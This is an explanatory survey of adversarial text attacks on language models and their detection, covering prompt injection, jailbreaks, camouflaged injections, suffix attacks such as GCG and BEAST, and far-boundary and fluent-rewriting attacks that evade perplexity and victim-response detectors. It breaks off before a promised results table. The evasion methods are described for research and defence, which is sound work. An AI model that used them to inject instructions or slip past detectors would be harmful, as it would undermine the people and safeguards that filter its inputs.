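# Robustness of instruction-tuned language models to adversarial text, and why camouflaged attacks can be harder to detect

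## What adversarial text is and how robustness and detection are measured

Adversarial text is text altered or written to make a language model err, although a careful reader would still give the original answer. A spammer who rewords a message until a filter lets it through produces adversarial text, and so does an engineer who does the same to test the filter. The practice predates modern language models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces attacks on spam filters back to 2004.

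Defenders can try to make the model robust, so that it keeps giving the right answer under attack. They can also add a separate detector that labels each input adversarial or clean. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other, because the few attacks that fool a robust model may be ones that no detector can tell from ordinary text, while a fragile model may be fooled mostly by attacks that are easy to detect. Researchers therefore ask separately whether the instruction-tuned models behind today's chat assistants resist adversarial text better than older classifiers did, and whether the attacks that still succeed against them are harder to detect.

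### The models under attack

A text classifier is a function f that takes a text x and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam". Developers have usually built one by fine-tuning, which means taking a model that has already learned general patterns of language and training it further on labelled examples of a single task. For example, in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) replaced the final layer, which scores possible next words, with a "classification head" that scores labels, and trained the result on 20,000 examples of each task. Their models had up to about 14 billion parameters, but a fine-tuned classifier of any size does only the task it was built for. In this field, the classical classifiers are these fine-tuned models and older neural networks trained from scratch for one labelling task.

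An instruction-tuned model was further trained on examples of instructions and good responses, and often on human preferences between responses. It can classify text without training on the task. The user writes a prompt that describes the labels and includes the text, then reads the model's answer. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used the chat models GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B this way and mapped each reply, written in ordinary words, to a label.

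A fine-tuned classifier computes a probability for every label, and many attacks use these probabilities to find edits that make the correct label less likely. A chat service may return only text, so Sultana and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only the predicted label. The same limit affects some detectors because they rely on the victim model's confidence scores.

### What counts as an adversarial example

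Adversarial attacks on images are defined numerically. In the definition that *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives, the attacker adds a change δ to the input x, so that x′ = x + δ, keeps the size of the change within a bound, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and succeeds if the model's output f(x′) differs from the true label y. If ε is small enough, a person cannot see the difference. In text, even a small change can be visible and alter the meaning, as when changing one letter turns "the museum is now open" into "the museum is not open".

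In text, meaning takes the place of the numerical bound. A text x′ is an adversarial version of x if

f(x) = y and f(x′) ≠ f(x), while y is still the true label of x′.

Researchers usually require x′ to stay close in meaning to x, as *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does, and assume that the correct label then stays the same. This assumption mostly holds, but *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an exception. If the task is to distinguish modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The meaning can also change without changing the label, since spam that advertises a different product is still spam.

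Morris and colleagues describe four kinds of conditions that an attack may have to meet: the altered text keeps its meaning, stays grammatical, overlaps with the original at the character level, and doesn't arouse a reader's suspicion. Attacks that swap words for synonyms try to meet all four. Attacks that use deliberate misspellings drop the grammar condition, and those that paraphrase the full text drop the overlap condition. Whether text arouses suspicion depends on the setting, because a sentence that looks natural in a young child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

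To check that an altered text keeps its meaning, Morris and colleagues propose asking people to rate how well the meaning was preserved, from 1 to 5, and accepting an average of at least 4. Automatic attacks run without human raters, so they rely on numerical similarity scores or a second language model as judge. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewording text, combines a model judge with edit distance, a count of the characters changed, because a verdict of "same meaning" is uninformative if the two texts are almost identical. Even when an attack passes such checks, researchers disagree about whether human readers would still give the text its original label.

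The edits themselves fall into three levels:

| Level | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Character | camouflage | cam0uflage |
| Word | The film was dull. | The movie was dull. |
| Sentence | The plot never gets going. | At no point does the story start to move. |

None of these edits would confuse a human reader. An attacker searches many such edits for one that changes the model's output.

### Three aims of an attacker

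The attacks described so far aim to make a model predict the wrong label. Attacks on instruction-following language models commonly have two other aims, and results for one aim do not carry over to another.

In a prompt injection, the attacker plants an instruction in material the model processes, such as a web page or an email, hoping the model will follow it instead of the user's instruction. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, so that nothing marks the planted instruction as data. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, and wants an answer the model would normally refuse to give. A jailbreak has no label to flip, so Howe and colleagues count it as successful when a model that refused a harmful question before the attack answers it afterwards, as judged by another language model.

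A single attack can combine these aims. One of the methods that Sultana and colleagues used for comparison inserts an instruction into a message to get the message mislabeled.

Telling whether a person or a machine wrote a text is a different task from all of these, but *Modeling the Attack* (2025) describes character, word and sentence edits that can also mislead detectors of machine-written text.

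### Three senses of camouflage

Writers on adversarial text use the word "camouflage" for three different things, and detectors face a different problem with each.

Adversarial text in its oldest sense is text with disguised spelling. *Camouflage Is All You Need* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2024) studies words written with look-alike digits and symbols, with punctuation between the letters, or with their syllables reversed. The disguise hides the word from the model but leaves the tampering easy to detect, since "W0rd cam0uflage" looks odd to a person and almost any statistical test would flag it.

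Fluent rewriting hides the tampering. Sultana and colleagues had language models reword messages so that the meaning stayed close to the original but the victim model assigned a different label. The reworded messages are grammatical and correctly spelled, with no odd words for a detector to find.

The third sense concerns prompt injection. Pai (2026), in *Blind Spots in the Guard*, uses the term "domain-camouflaged injection" for a planted instruction that matches the vocabulary and tone of the surrounding document, so that in a financial report it reads like a financial analyst's remark. *PARSE* (2026), a paper on defences, uses the same term. This kind of attack has no original sentence whose meaning it must preserve, so the natural comparison is with a blunt injection that has the same goal but is worded as an explicit command. Pai measures the effect of camouflage as the detection rate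 for blunt injections minus the rate for camouflaged ones.

Fluent rewriting and document imitation both produce text that resembles ordinary text of its kind. These two methods matter most for the claim that newer attacks are harder to detect.

### Measuring robustness

The standard measure of robustness is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = inputs handled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it ÷ inputs handled correctly before the attack

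Suppose a model labels 950 of 1,000 texts correctly, and an attack then flips 190 of those 950. The attack success rate is 190/950, or 20%. The model now mislabels 240 texts, but it already mislabeled 50 of them before the attack. Howe and colleagues exclude those 50 because they might reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of robustness. This matters when comparing models of different strength, because the weaker model starts with more errors. Some papers instead report accuracy after the attack, which equals the original accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack success rate (here 95% × 80% = 76%).

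A success rate also depends on the attacker's effort and on how strictly the researchers require the text to keep its meaning, so it is weak evidence of a model's robustness unless both are reported. Sultana and colleagues allowed up to eight rounds of revision per text and counted an attack as failed if no version had both fooled the victim and passed the similarity check by then.

The definition changes again for prompt injection, where Pai measures the share of trials in which the model followed the planted instruction. This is a natural choice, but it differs from the share of flipped labels.

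### Measuring detection

Most detectors compute a score for each text and flag the text if the score passes a threshold. One of the simplest scores is perplexity, which expresses how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text W of N words, to which the model assigns the probability P(W), Baeldung, a tutorial site for programmers, gives the formula

perplexity(W) = P(W)^(−1/N)

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, where a token is a word or piece of a word. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Garbled text has higher perplexity than fluent text.

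Because perplexity averages over all the words in a text, one strange word raises it less in a longer text. If three words in a four-word text have probability 1/10 and the fourth, a strange substitute, has probability 1/10,000, the perplexity is about 56. In a 100-word text whose other words all have probability 1/10, the same substitute raises the perplexity only from 10 to about 10.7. Some detectors therefore compute perplexity over short windows of text, a variant that Sultana and colleagues also tested. Neither version can detect an attack in which every word is natural.

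Whatever the score, the results of a detector fit into a table of four counts. Here is an invented detector on a balanced test set:

| | Flagged | Passed as clean |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 attacks | 900 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) |
| 1,000 clean texts | 100 false positives (FP) | 900 true negatives (TN) |

The common measures follow from these counts:

- detection rate, also called recall or true-positive rate = TP / (TP + FN) = 90%
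- miss rate, or false-negative rate = FN / (TP + FN) = 10%
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 10%
- accuracy = (TP + TN) / all texts = 90%
- precision, the share of flagged texts that are attacks = TP / (TP + FP) = 90%
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.90

A detector that catches 900 of 1,000 attacks and wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 clean texts has an accuracy of 90%, but a mail service or chat assistant could hardly tolerate that many false alarms, especially where attacks are rare. If the operator accepts a false-positive rate of only 1%, the threshold must rise until no more than 10 clean texts are flagged. The detector will then also miss some of the 900 attacks it caught before. It could lose almost none of them or all of them, depending on how its scores are distributed, which accuracy does not measure. Another detector could catch 810 attacks and flag only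 10 clean texts. Its accuracy is also 90% and its F1 is almost the same, at 0.89, but it detects 81% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Researchers often avoid the choice of threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area beneath it has a simple reading:

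AUROC = probability that a random attack scores higher than a random clean text

with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A high AUROC can still hide failure at the strict end of the curve. If 20 clean texts in 1,000 score higher than every attack, and every attack scores higher than the other 980, the AUROC is 0.98. At a false-positive rate of 1% the detector catches nothing.

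A detection rate is therefore informative when it is reported at a stated, low false-positive rate, but papers use different ones. Zhu and colleagues report detection at a false-positive rate of 10%, while Sultana and colleagues report the miss rate of their perplexity detectors at 1%. These results are not directly comparable, because allowing ten times as many false alarms makes any detector look better. Pai's detectors output either "injected" or "clean", and the five measures Pai defines do not include a false-positive rate.

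### Attacks that succeed and escape detection

An attack does its damage only if it fools the victim and also gets past the detector. The share of attempted attacks that do both is the undetected success rate:

undetected success rate = attack success rate × miss rate among successful attacks

Robustness and detectability need separate measurement because the rate of undetected successful attacks is the product of the attack success rate and the detector's miss rate on successful attacks. Suppose that 60% of attacks on an older classifier succeed and the detector misses 10% of those. Then 6% of all attempts succeed undetected. If a newer model cuts the success rate to 20% but the detector misses 20% of the successful attacks, the undetected rate falls to 4%, even though successful attacks have become harder to detect. If the detector misses 40%, the undetected rate rises to 8%, and the newer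 model is less well protected than the older one despite being more robust.

The miss rate in this formula must come from successful attacks only. If 20 of 100 attacks succeed and the detector misses 30, including 15 of the successful ones, the undetected success rate is 15%. Multiplying the success rate by the overall miss rate would instead give 20% × 30% = 6%. Sultana and colleagues mark the detection result as not applicable wherever an attack never succeeded, which suggests that they ran their detectors only on successful attacks and that their figures fit the formula. Pai's detection rate covers all trials with a planted instruction, including those in which the model did not follow it. Multiplying Pai's success rate by the corresponding miss rate would therefore give the undetected success rate only if detection and success were independent.

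## Theoretical arguments that robustness makes attacks harder, or easier, to detect

The measured detection rate can differ between two victim models even if the detector flags the same texts for both. Researchers usually compute the rate over successful attacks only, and a more robust victim changes which attacks succeed. Three further arguments concern the victim's reaction to an attack, the size of the edits an attacker needs, and a theorem that relates detection to classification. They do not all support the same conclusion about whether robustness makes attacks harder or easier to detect.

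### Selection among attempted attacks

Test sets for detectors leave out failed attacks. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, describe two standard set-ups, which differ in whether the clean texts come from the same sample as the attacked ones. In both, researchers attack texts that the victim model classifies correctly and keep only the attacks that change the label. Yoo and colleagues note that including failed attacks would make a test set more challenging and that such a set "may be closer to the real world". Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, also excluded failed attacks.

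In an invented example of how this can affect a detection rate, an attacker makes 100 crude attempts and 100 subtle ones. The detector flags 90% of the crude texts and 20% of the subtle ones, whichever victim model they target.

| | Weak victim | Strong victim |
|---|---|---|
| Crude attacks that succeed | 80 | 5 |
| Subtle attacks that succeed | 80 | 40 |
| Successful attacks detected | 72 + 16 = 88 | 4.5 + 8 = 12.5 |
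| Successful attacks missed | 72 | 32.5 |
| Detection rate among successful attacks | 55% | 28% |
| Undetected success rate, out of 200 attempts | 36% | 16% |

The detection rate falls by half, although the detector is unchanged and its rate over all 200 attempts would be 55% for both victims. Harm also falls, by more than half, because the strong victim resists most of the attacks that the detector misses.

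Selection alone cannot increase the number of missed attacks. If the strong victim falls only to attacks that also fool the weak one, its undetected successful attacks are a subset of the weak victim's. The number could rise if the attacker changed tactics, but not easily. If the attacker gave up on crude attempts and made 200 subtle ones, the strong victim would fall to 80 of them and the detector would miss 64, still fewer than the 72 it misses with the weak victim. A miss rate also cannot exceed 100%. The detector misses 45% of the successful attacks on the weak victim, so any victim that suffers less than 45% as many successful attacks has fewer undetected ones, however poor detection becomes.

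Robustness can also make attacks easier to detect. If 40 crude attacks and 5 subtle ones succeeded against a strong victim model, the detection rate would be 82%. This could happen if a newer model handled synonyms well but still misread disguised spelling.

Some edits recorded as successful attacks are not attacks, because they change the correct label. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to relabel attacked reviews that their detector, also named ADDMU, had caught or missed. One set consisted of sentences from SST-2, a collection of film review sentences, altered by BAE, an attack that takes its replacement words from a language model. In that set, the workers found that 59.7% of the missed attacks had reversed the sentiment of the sentence, compared with 13.6% of the detected ones. One of these reversals replaced "bright" with "bad". In three other combinations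 of dataset and attack, 36% to 43% of the missed attacks had reversed the sentiment, compared with 13% to 23% of the detected ones.

Even a model that always agreed with careful readers would be counted as fooled by such texts, and a detector would not be expected to flag them, since they are ordinary negative reviews. If a robust victim model resists most genuine attacks, these cases could make up a larger share of its recorded failures, which would lower the measured detection rate without any loss of security.

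### Attacks near the decision boundary

Some detectors depend on the victim model itself. These victim-response detectors edit the input slightly and check how much the model's output or internal state changes. They assume that an attacked text sits just past a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model's two leading labels tie. Zhu and colleagues give the reasoning for word-substitution attacks. The attacker wants to preserve the meaning, so they push the text only just across the boundary. The wrong label depends on a few jointly chosen words, so masking them should undo it, whereas masking a few words in a clean text should have little effect.

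Tuck and Verma found support for this in the victim model's internal representations. They masked one word at a time and measured how far the representation of the text moved. On average, it moved 1.89 times as far for attacked texts as for clean ones. The ratio was almost the same, 1.88, when they chose the masked words at random, so the instability may not be confined to the altered words. However, they masked 20 words per text, and 20 random words from a short news item are likely to include several altered ones.

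Attacks end up near the boundary partly because the usual search stops as soon as the label changes. Yin and colleagues let the search continue until the victim model assigned the wrong label a probability of at least 0.9 (0.7 on one dataset), and called the results far-boundary attacks. They chose these thresholds so that the victim would be about as confident on attacked texts as on natural ones. The table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 10% for TextFooler, an attack that swaps important words for synonyms, against a BERT classifier on SST-2.

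| Detector | What it examines | Ordinary attack | Far-boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | The victim's confidence | 64.0% | 31.2% |
| RDE (the detector of Yoo and colleagues) | How typical the victim's internal features are | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| ADDMU | How the output varies when words are masked or parts of the network are switched off | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Perplexity | The text alone | 31.2% | 41.9% |

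Yin and colleagues overstate the failure of the older detectors when they call them worse than random guessing on such attacks. They base this on F1 scores below 0.5, the score of a coin flip, but a coin flip also flags half of all clean texts. A random detector held to a false-positive rate of 10% would have an F1 of about 0.17, and RDE's AUROC was still 0.815. The loss in detection is nevertheless large, and human raters found that far-boundary attacks on SST-2 preserved meaning almost as well as ordinary ones (3.90 against 3.96 on a five-point scale).

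ADDMU lost only five percentage points, so a text can be far from the boundary, as measured by the victim's confidence, and still be fragile. Rewriting the whole text could remove the fragility as well. Suppose a simple classifier adds up a score for each word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. A 20-word review has a score of 0.1 per word, or 2.0 in total. One attack replaces a single word with one that scores −2.4, which brings the total to −0.5. Masking that word raises the total to 1.9 and corrects the label. Another attack rewrites the review so that every word scores −0.025. The total is again −0.5, so the text is just as close to the boundary, but the label no longer depends on a particular word. Masking any five words only raises the total to −0.375, which leaves the label wrong.

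Real models do not simply add up word scores, and a rewritten text may still be unstable in a way that a detector could find, for instance by paraphrasing it again. The example only shows that there is no reason to expect a detector built to find a few decisive words to work when a text has none. Zhu and colleagues did not test this. They left out sentence-level attacks because older work had found that these rarely succeed and preserve meaning poorly, but that work predates rewriting by chat models.

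Moving an adversarial input far from the decision boundary can make it easier to detect. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) observes that a natural image keeps its label under random noise but can be given some wrong label in a few deliberate steps. An attacker who wants an adversarial image to withstand noise too must move it far from the boundary, and changing its label again then takes unusually many steps. The defence therefore tests both whether an image withstands noise and how many steps it takes to change its label. Similar tests might work for text, but the steps are tiny continuous changes to pixels, and words cannot be changed that way.

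### Larger edits leave more traces

A more robust model may also make attacks easier to detect by forcing the attacker to change more. In *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) state as a general rule that, of two attacks that do equal damage, the one against the more robust model is easier to detect. Their experiments support only part of this rule. They added malicious points to the training data of a linear model and found that more damaging points looked more like outliers. They did not compare models of different robustness or test attacks that alter the input to a trained model.

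Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples*, compared attacks on two models using images of handwritten digits. One model had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. The detector, which they adapted from methods for finding hidden messages in pictures, predicts each pixel from its neighbours and flags an image if the pixels differ too much from the predictions. It flagged no clean image in any test. The attacker could change each pixel by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 1.

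| Largest change per pixel (ε) | Detected, ordinary victim | Detected, adversarially trained victim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

Larger edits were easier to detect on both victim models, as the argument predicts. At equal size, however, attacks on the robust model were much harder to detect. Schöttle and colleagues counted every attacked image, including those that failed to fool the model, so selecting only successful attacks cannot explain the gap. In their first checks, attacks on the robust model changed more pixels and spread the changes more evenly, which kept each pixel closer to its predicted value.

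The robust victim was still much safer. With the detector in front of it, accuracy stayed at or above 96% at every ε, because the small attacks that escaped detection rarely fooled the model, and the detector caught most of the large ones that would have fooled it. With the same detector, the ordinary victim's accuracy fell to little more than 50%. The attacks were optimised against the victim but not the detector, so an adaptive attacker might do better than these figures suggest.

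For text, the best evidence comes from the far-boundary attacks, if an attacker with a stricter goal can stand in for one facing a more robust model. Perplexity was the only detector in the earlier table that did better on these attacks. Yin and colleagues tested four datasets and four attacks, and perplexity's detection rate rose in 12 of the 16 combinations, including all eight with word-level attacks. The four exceptions all involved character-level attacks. An attacker who keeps swapping words to fool a more robust model apparently has to accept odder words.

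An attacker can change more of a text without making it more unusual. In an image, a bigger change usually leaves a bigger disturbance, but a paraphrase may replace nearly every word and still read more smoothly than the original, with a lower perplexity. The argument that robustness makes attacks easier to detect by forcing larger edits therefore applies to attackers who keep making the same kind of edit. It is weak if robustness leads them to rewrite the text fluently instead.

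### Tramèr's theorem

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) considers the strongest possible attacker within a fixed distance, so its result does not depend on any particular method of attack. It defines a detector as a classifier with one extra output, "reject". The detector is robust on an input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Requiring the correct label on x rules out a detector that rejects everything. An ordinary classifier, which cannot reject, is robust on x at distance ε if it labels x and all those versions correctly.

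The theorem holds for any metric, a measure of distance that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z):

If a detector is robust at distance ε on all but a fraction β of inputs, one can use it to build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 on all but at most a fraction β of inputs.

The classifier handles an incoming, possibly altered input x′ as follows:

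1. Run the detector on x′. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose x′ lies within ε/2 of an original input x on which the detector is robust. The detector then accepts x, and any input it accepts within ε of x has the correct label. If it accepts x′, the label of x′ is therefore correct. If it rejects x′, the search will find an accepted input within ε/2 of x′, because x is one. By the triangle inequality, any input the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so its label is also correct.

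Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors, because two errors cannot turn one codeword into the other. The receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearer codeword.

The classifier is impractical because of the search in step 2. If the detector is a deep neural network, no known efficient method is guaranteed to find an input it accepts, and the search has to run again for each rejected input. With text the search is finite, but it is feasible only for small edits. If every word has five possible substitutes, a 160-word review has more than 10²² versions with exactly ten words swapped.

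An impractical classifier can still help judge claims about detectors. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and Tramèr points to evidence that a shortage of data limits robust classification more than a shortage of computing power does. A detector is therefore suspect if it implies a classifier far better than any known one. Tramèr examined 14 published image detectors, and 12 implied such a classifier. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% against attacks at distance 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at distance 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the evaluations had used fixed attacks instead of adaptive ones, and stronger attacks later broke many of the detectors.

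Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at distance ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any other input within ε/2. This is a victim-response detector that tries every possible small edit instead of a few. If the victim is robust up to ε/2 on an input, an attack must go further than ε/2 to succeed, and this ideal detector catches every successful attack out to ε. A more robust victim widens that range. So within a limited distance, and with unlimited computing power, robustness makes attacks easier to detect. Real detectors try only a few edits, and the theorem gives no guarantee beyond ε, where a complete rewrite is likely to lie.

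The two theorems imply that a reject option roughly doubles the size of the change a defender can tolerate. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) shows that the gain can be larger if the defender also retrains the model on the incoming, unlabelled inputs. In theory, a defender who does both can tolerate changes three times as large as one who only retrains, although the method may fail to find a suitable model. On small colour images, the method reached 73.9% accuracy under attack. Accuracy fell to 51.6% without the reject option but only to 72.5% without the incoming inputs, so the reject option contributed much more.

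### Distances between texts

The proof of the first theorem doesn't require the inputs to be images, so the theorem also applies to text if the distance between inputs is a metric. The number of changed words and the number of inserted, deleted or replaced characters are both metrics.

The reverse theorem is less straightforward because its proof requires a point halfway between the original and the attack. A text with six swapped words has a midpoint with three, but a text with one swapped word has no midpoint. For word swaps, a classifier robust to k swaps therefore gives a detector robust to 2k, provided that the half-altered texts count as possible inputs even if they are ungrammatical. The theorem of Palumbo and colleagues has stricter conditions. Every permitted change must be reversible and must divide into three smaller permitted changes, but a single word swap cannot be divided.

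Text attacks rarely limit their changes by a plain count of edits. Yin and colleagues treat the conditions on grammar and meaning as yes-or-no tests. TextFooler, for example, requires a cosine similarity above 0.5 between numerical representations of the two sentences. The angle between the representations satisfies the triangle inequality, although cosine similarity does not directly give a metric. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, so a detector robust up to 60° would imply a classifier robust up to 30°, a similarity of about 0.87. Human judgements of "same meaning" cannot be converted into a metric in this way, because each step in a chain of paraphrases may preserve the meaning well enough while the last version means something different from the first.

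Even with a proper metric, the theorem can be useless when a small change turns one clean text into another with a different correct label. For example, changing one letter turns a sentence saying the museum is "now open" into one saying it is "not open". A detector must accept the second sentence as a clean text but also reject it as an altered version of the first. No detector can be robust on both sentences at a distance of one letter, so for such pairs there is no robust detector for the theorem to convert into a classifier. Tramèr found the same problem in one of the image evaluations, which allowed changes larger than the typical distance between an image and the nearest image of another class. The theory fits camouflaged prompt injections even less well, because they have no original text.

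### What theory leaves to experiment

Whether robustness makes attacks harder to detect depends on which attacks still succeed against a robust model. If attackers respond to a more robust model by swapping more words, their attacks should be easier to detect by perplexity. If they turn to fluent rewriting, detection by perplexity and by searching for decisive words may both fail, and no theorem sets a useful limit on how often. An experiment can answer the question only for particular attacks and detectors, and it has to report results separately for each kind of attack.

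## Experiments on whether stronger language models resist adversarial text

One language model can be stronger than another because it has more parameters, learned from more data, was trained to withstand attacks, or reasons for longer before answering. Some of these advantages protect a model better than others, and how much each one helps depends on the attack.

The most thorough experiments used open models released before 2025, so their success rates are a poor guide to how often an attack would work today. The experiments still matter because researchers could apply the same attacks to many sizes of one model, which outsiders cannot do with current commercial models. Evidence on current models comes mainly from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a release. The robustness figures in system cards mostly cover prompt injections and jailbreaks, not text altered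 to get a wrong label.

### Model size alone

Howe and colleagues designed their study to isolate the effect of model size. They used Pythia, a family of ten models that share one design and one training set of about 300 billion tokens. After conversion into classifiers, the models had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The researchers also used Qwen2.5, a more capable family trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, in sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

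The experiments used six classification tasks. Two were conventional, detecting spam emails and judging whether IMDB film reviews were positive. In two others, models chose which of two conversations had the more helpful assistant or the more harmless one. The last two were simple tasks, checking whether two passwords matched and comparing the lengths of two words. A seventh test, StrongREJECT, measured whether chat models refused harmful requests.

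All three attacks add a short string of tokens to otherwise unchanged text. RandomToken adds ten random tokens and draws new ones until the label flips or the budget runs out. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) requires access to the model's internals, which it uses to find promising replacements for its ten tokens over many rounds. BEAST needs only the model's outputs and builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time, keeping the best candidates at each step. The strings are mostly nonsense that a careful reader would ignore, but they are not always easy to filter out. BEAST picks tokens to which a language model assigns high probability, and on a sample of texts it got past a perplexity filter.

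On IMDB, GCG flipped almost 100% of reviews against the smallest Pythia model and under 20% against the largest. On Spam, its success rate rose as the model grew from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. On the word-length task, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and the harmlessness task, but not on Spam, and not clearly on the helpfulness task. Success rates can be compared between sizes but not between tasks, because GCG ran for ten rounds on some tasks and only two on others.

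Accuracy on clean text was a poor guide to how well the models resisted attacks. On Spam, the smallest Pythia model scored at least 98% and the largest at least 99%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have seen little difference between them.

Robustness improved steadily with size only on the refusal test, which used the Instruct versions of Qwen2.5. These models had already had safety training. Howe and colleagues believe that this training explains the trend, because in their own training experiments larger models learned more from each example. The comparison cannot confirm this, since the refusal test differs from the others in its task as well as in the models' training. The trend may be stronger than it looks, because the attack success rate covers only questions that the model refused before any attack. The smallest model refused about 56% of the harmful questions and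 the largest 98%, so the smallest model's rate probably leaves out the requests on which it was weakest.

### The attacker's budget

Success rose smoothly with the amount of computation the attacker spent. Howe and colleagues describe the relation with a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log₁₀(p / (1 − p)) = a · log₁₀(C) + b

Here p is the attack success rate and C is the attacker's compute. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), grow in proportion to C raised to the power a. If a is 0.5, an attacker who uses 100 times as much compute multiplies the odds by 10, which raises a success rate of 1% to about 9%, or one of 50% to about 91%.

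A success rate measured at one budget is therefore a single point on a curve, and two models with the same rate at a small budget can have very different rates at a large one if a differs between them. In most combinations of model family, task and attack, a was smaller for larger models, so extra effort helped the attacker less. On Spam, however, BEAST gained more from extra effort against larger models in both families.

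For these comparisons, the researchers expressed the attacker's compute as a fraction of the compute used to train the model. In absolute terms, a larger model always takes more compute to attack, because every attempt requires running it. Larger Pythia models took more rounds to fool, but Qwen2.5 models of all sizes took about the same number.

### Training on attacks

Adversarial training improved robustness more, and more reliably, than increasing model size did. In each round, Howe and colleagues altered some of the training texts to fool the current model and added 200 of these attacked texts to a growing pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and the clean data. They strengthened the attack from round to round because an attack of fixed strength soon stopped working.

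On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, usually with no loss of accuracy on clean text. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation in total, because each round required more. Where larger models started out more robust, they kept their lead but did not extend it.

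Adversarial training also took little compute. On Spam, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's original training compute succeeded half of the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute, about as much as attacking ten texts, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

An attacker can use a different attack from the one the defender trained on, so the researchers also tested each model on attacks that were not in its training.

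| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, string at the end | GCG with twice as many rounds | Protection carried over at every size |
| GCG, string at the end | BEAST, string at the end | Protection carried over at every size |
| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string 90% of the way through | Large models kept most of the protection; small ones gained slowly or stopped improving |
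| GCG, string at the end | GCG, string at the start | No model was reliably protected |
| Random tokens at the end | GCG, string at the end | Success fell from above 95% to below 75% for small models; large ones gained less |

Larger models did better when the string was moved a short way into the text, which is some evidence that they learn a more general lesson from the same examples. But even the largest model tested did not ignore the string when it came at the start, whereas a person who had learned to ignore nonsense at the end of an email would also ignore it at the beginning. The researchers ran this last test only once per model because it was expensive, but the failure was clear.

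### Attack compute against defence compute

Attackers and defenders both benefit from more compute, so Howe and colleagues asked which benefits more. For models trained for different lengths of time against GCG, they estimated how much compute an attacker would need to succeed on 2% of texts. For every model size they studied, plotting this against the defender's training compute on logarithmic scales gave a line with a slope below 1, meaning that doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed.

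With a slope of 0.5, for example, if the defender doubled the training compute, an attacker would need only 41% more compute to keep succeeding 2% of the time. An attacker who also doubled their compute could then succeed more often. With a slope of 1, the success rate would stay at 2% if both sides doubled their compute. The slope was even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

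Larger models shifted the whole line in the defender's favour, so the attacker needed more compute to overcome a given amount of adversarial training. If that continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it, but this extrapolates from one kind of defence and models of up to about 12 billion parameters. The slopes also don't reflect that the attacker's compute is for a single text, whereas adversarial training is done once and protects the model on every text it later reads, which favours the defender. A spammer who had to run GCG separately on each of a million messages would be at a great disadvantage, although one who found a string that worked on all of them would not.

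### Character edits and word swaps

A spammer is more likely to reword a message than to add nonsense to it. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, tested such edits with their BODEGA benchmark. They compared a BiLSTM (a small neural network trained from scratch), BERT, and two sizes of Gemma, a family of open language models Google released in 2024. They fine-tuned the pretrained models to recognise partisan news, propaganda, false claims and rumours. Each false claim came with evidence refuting it. The attacker could query the classifier without limit and see its confidence.

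They report that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on BERT, and conclude that newer models are often more vulnerable. Their detailed results are less uniform. For texts that the classifier had correctly labelled as not credible, the table gives the share whose label changed to "credible" after an attack. DeepWordBug alters, adds, removes or reorders characters. BERT-ATTACK replaces words with alternatives that a language model finds likely in context.

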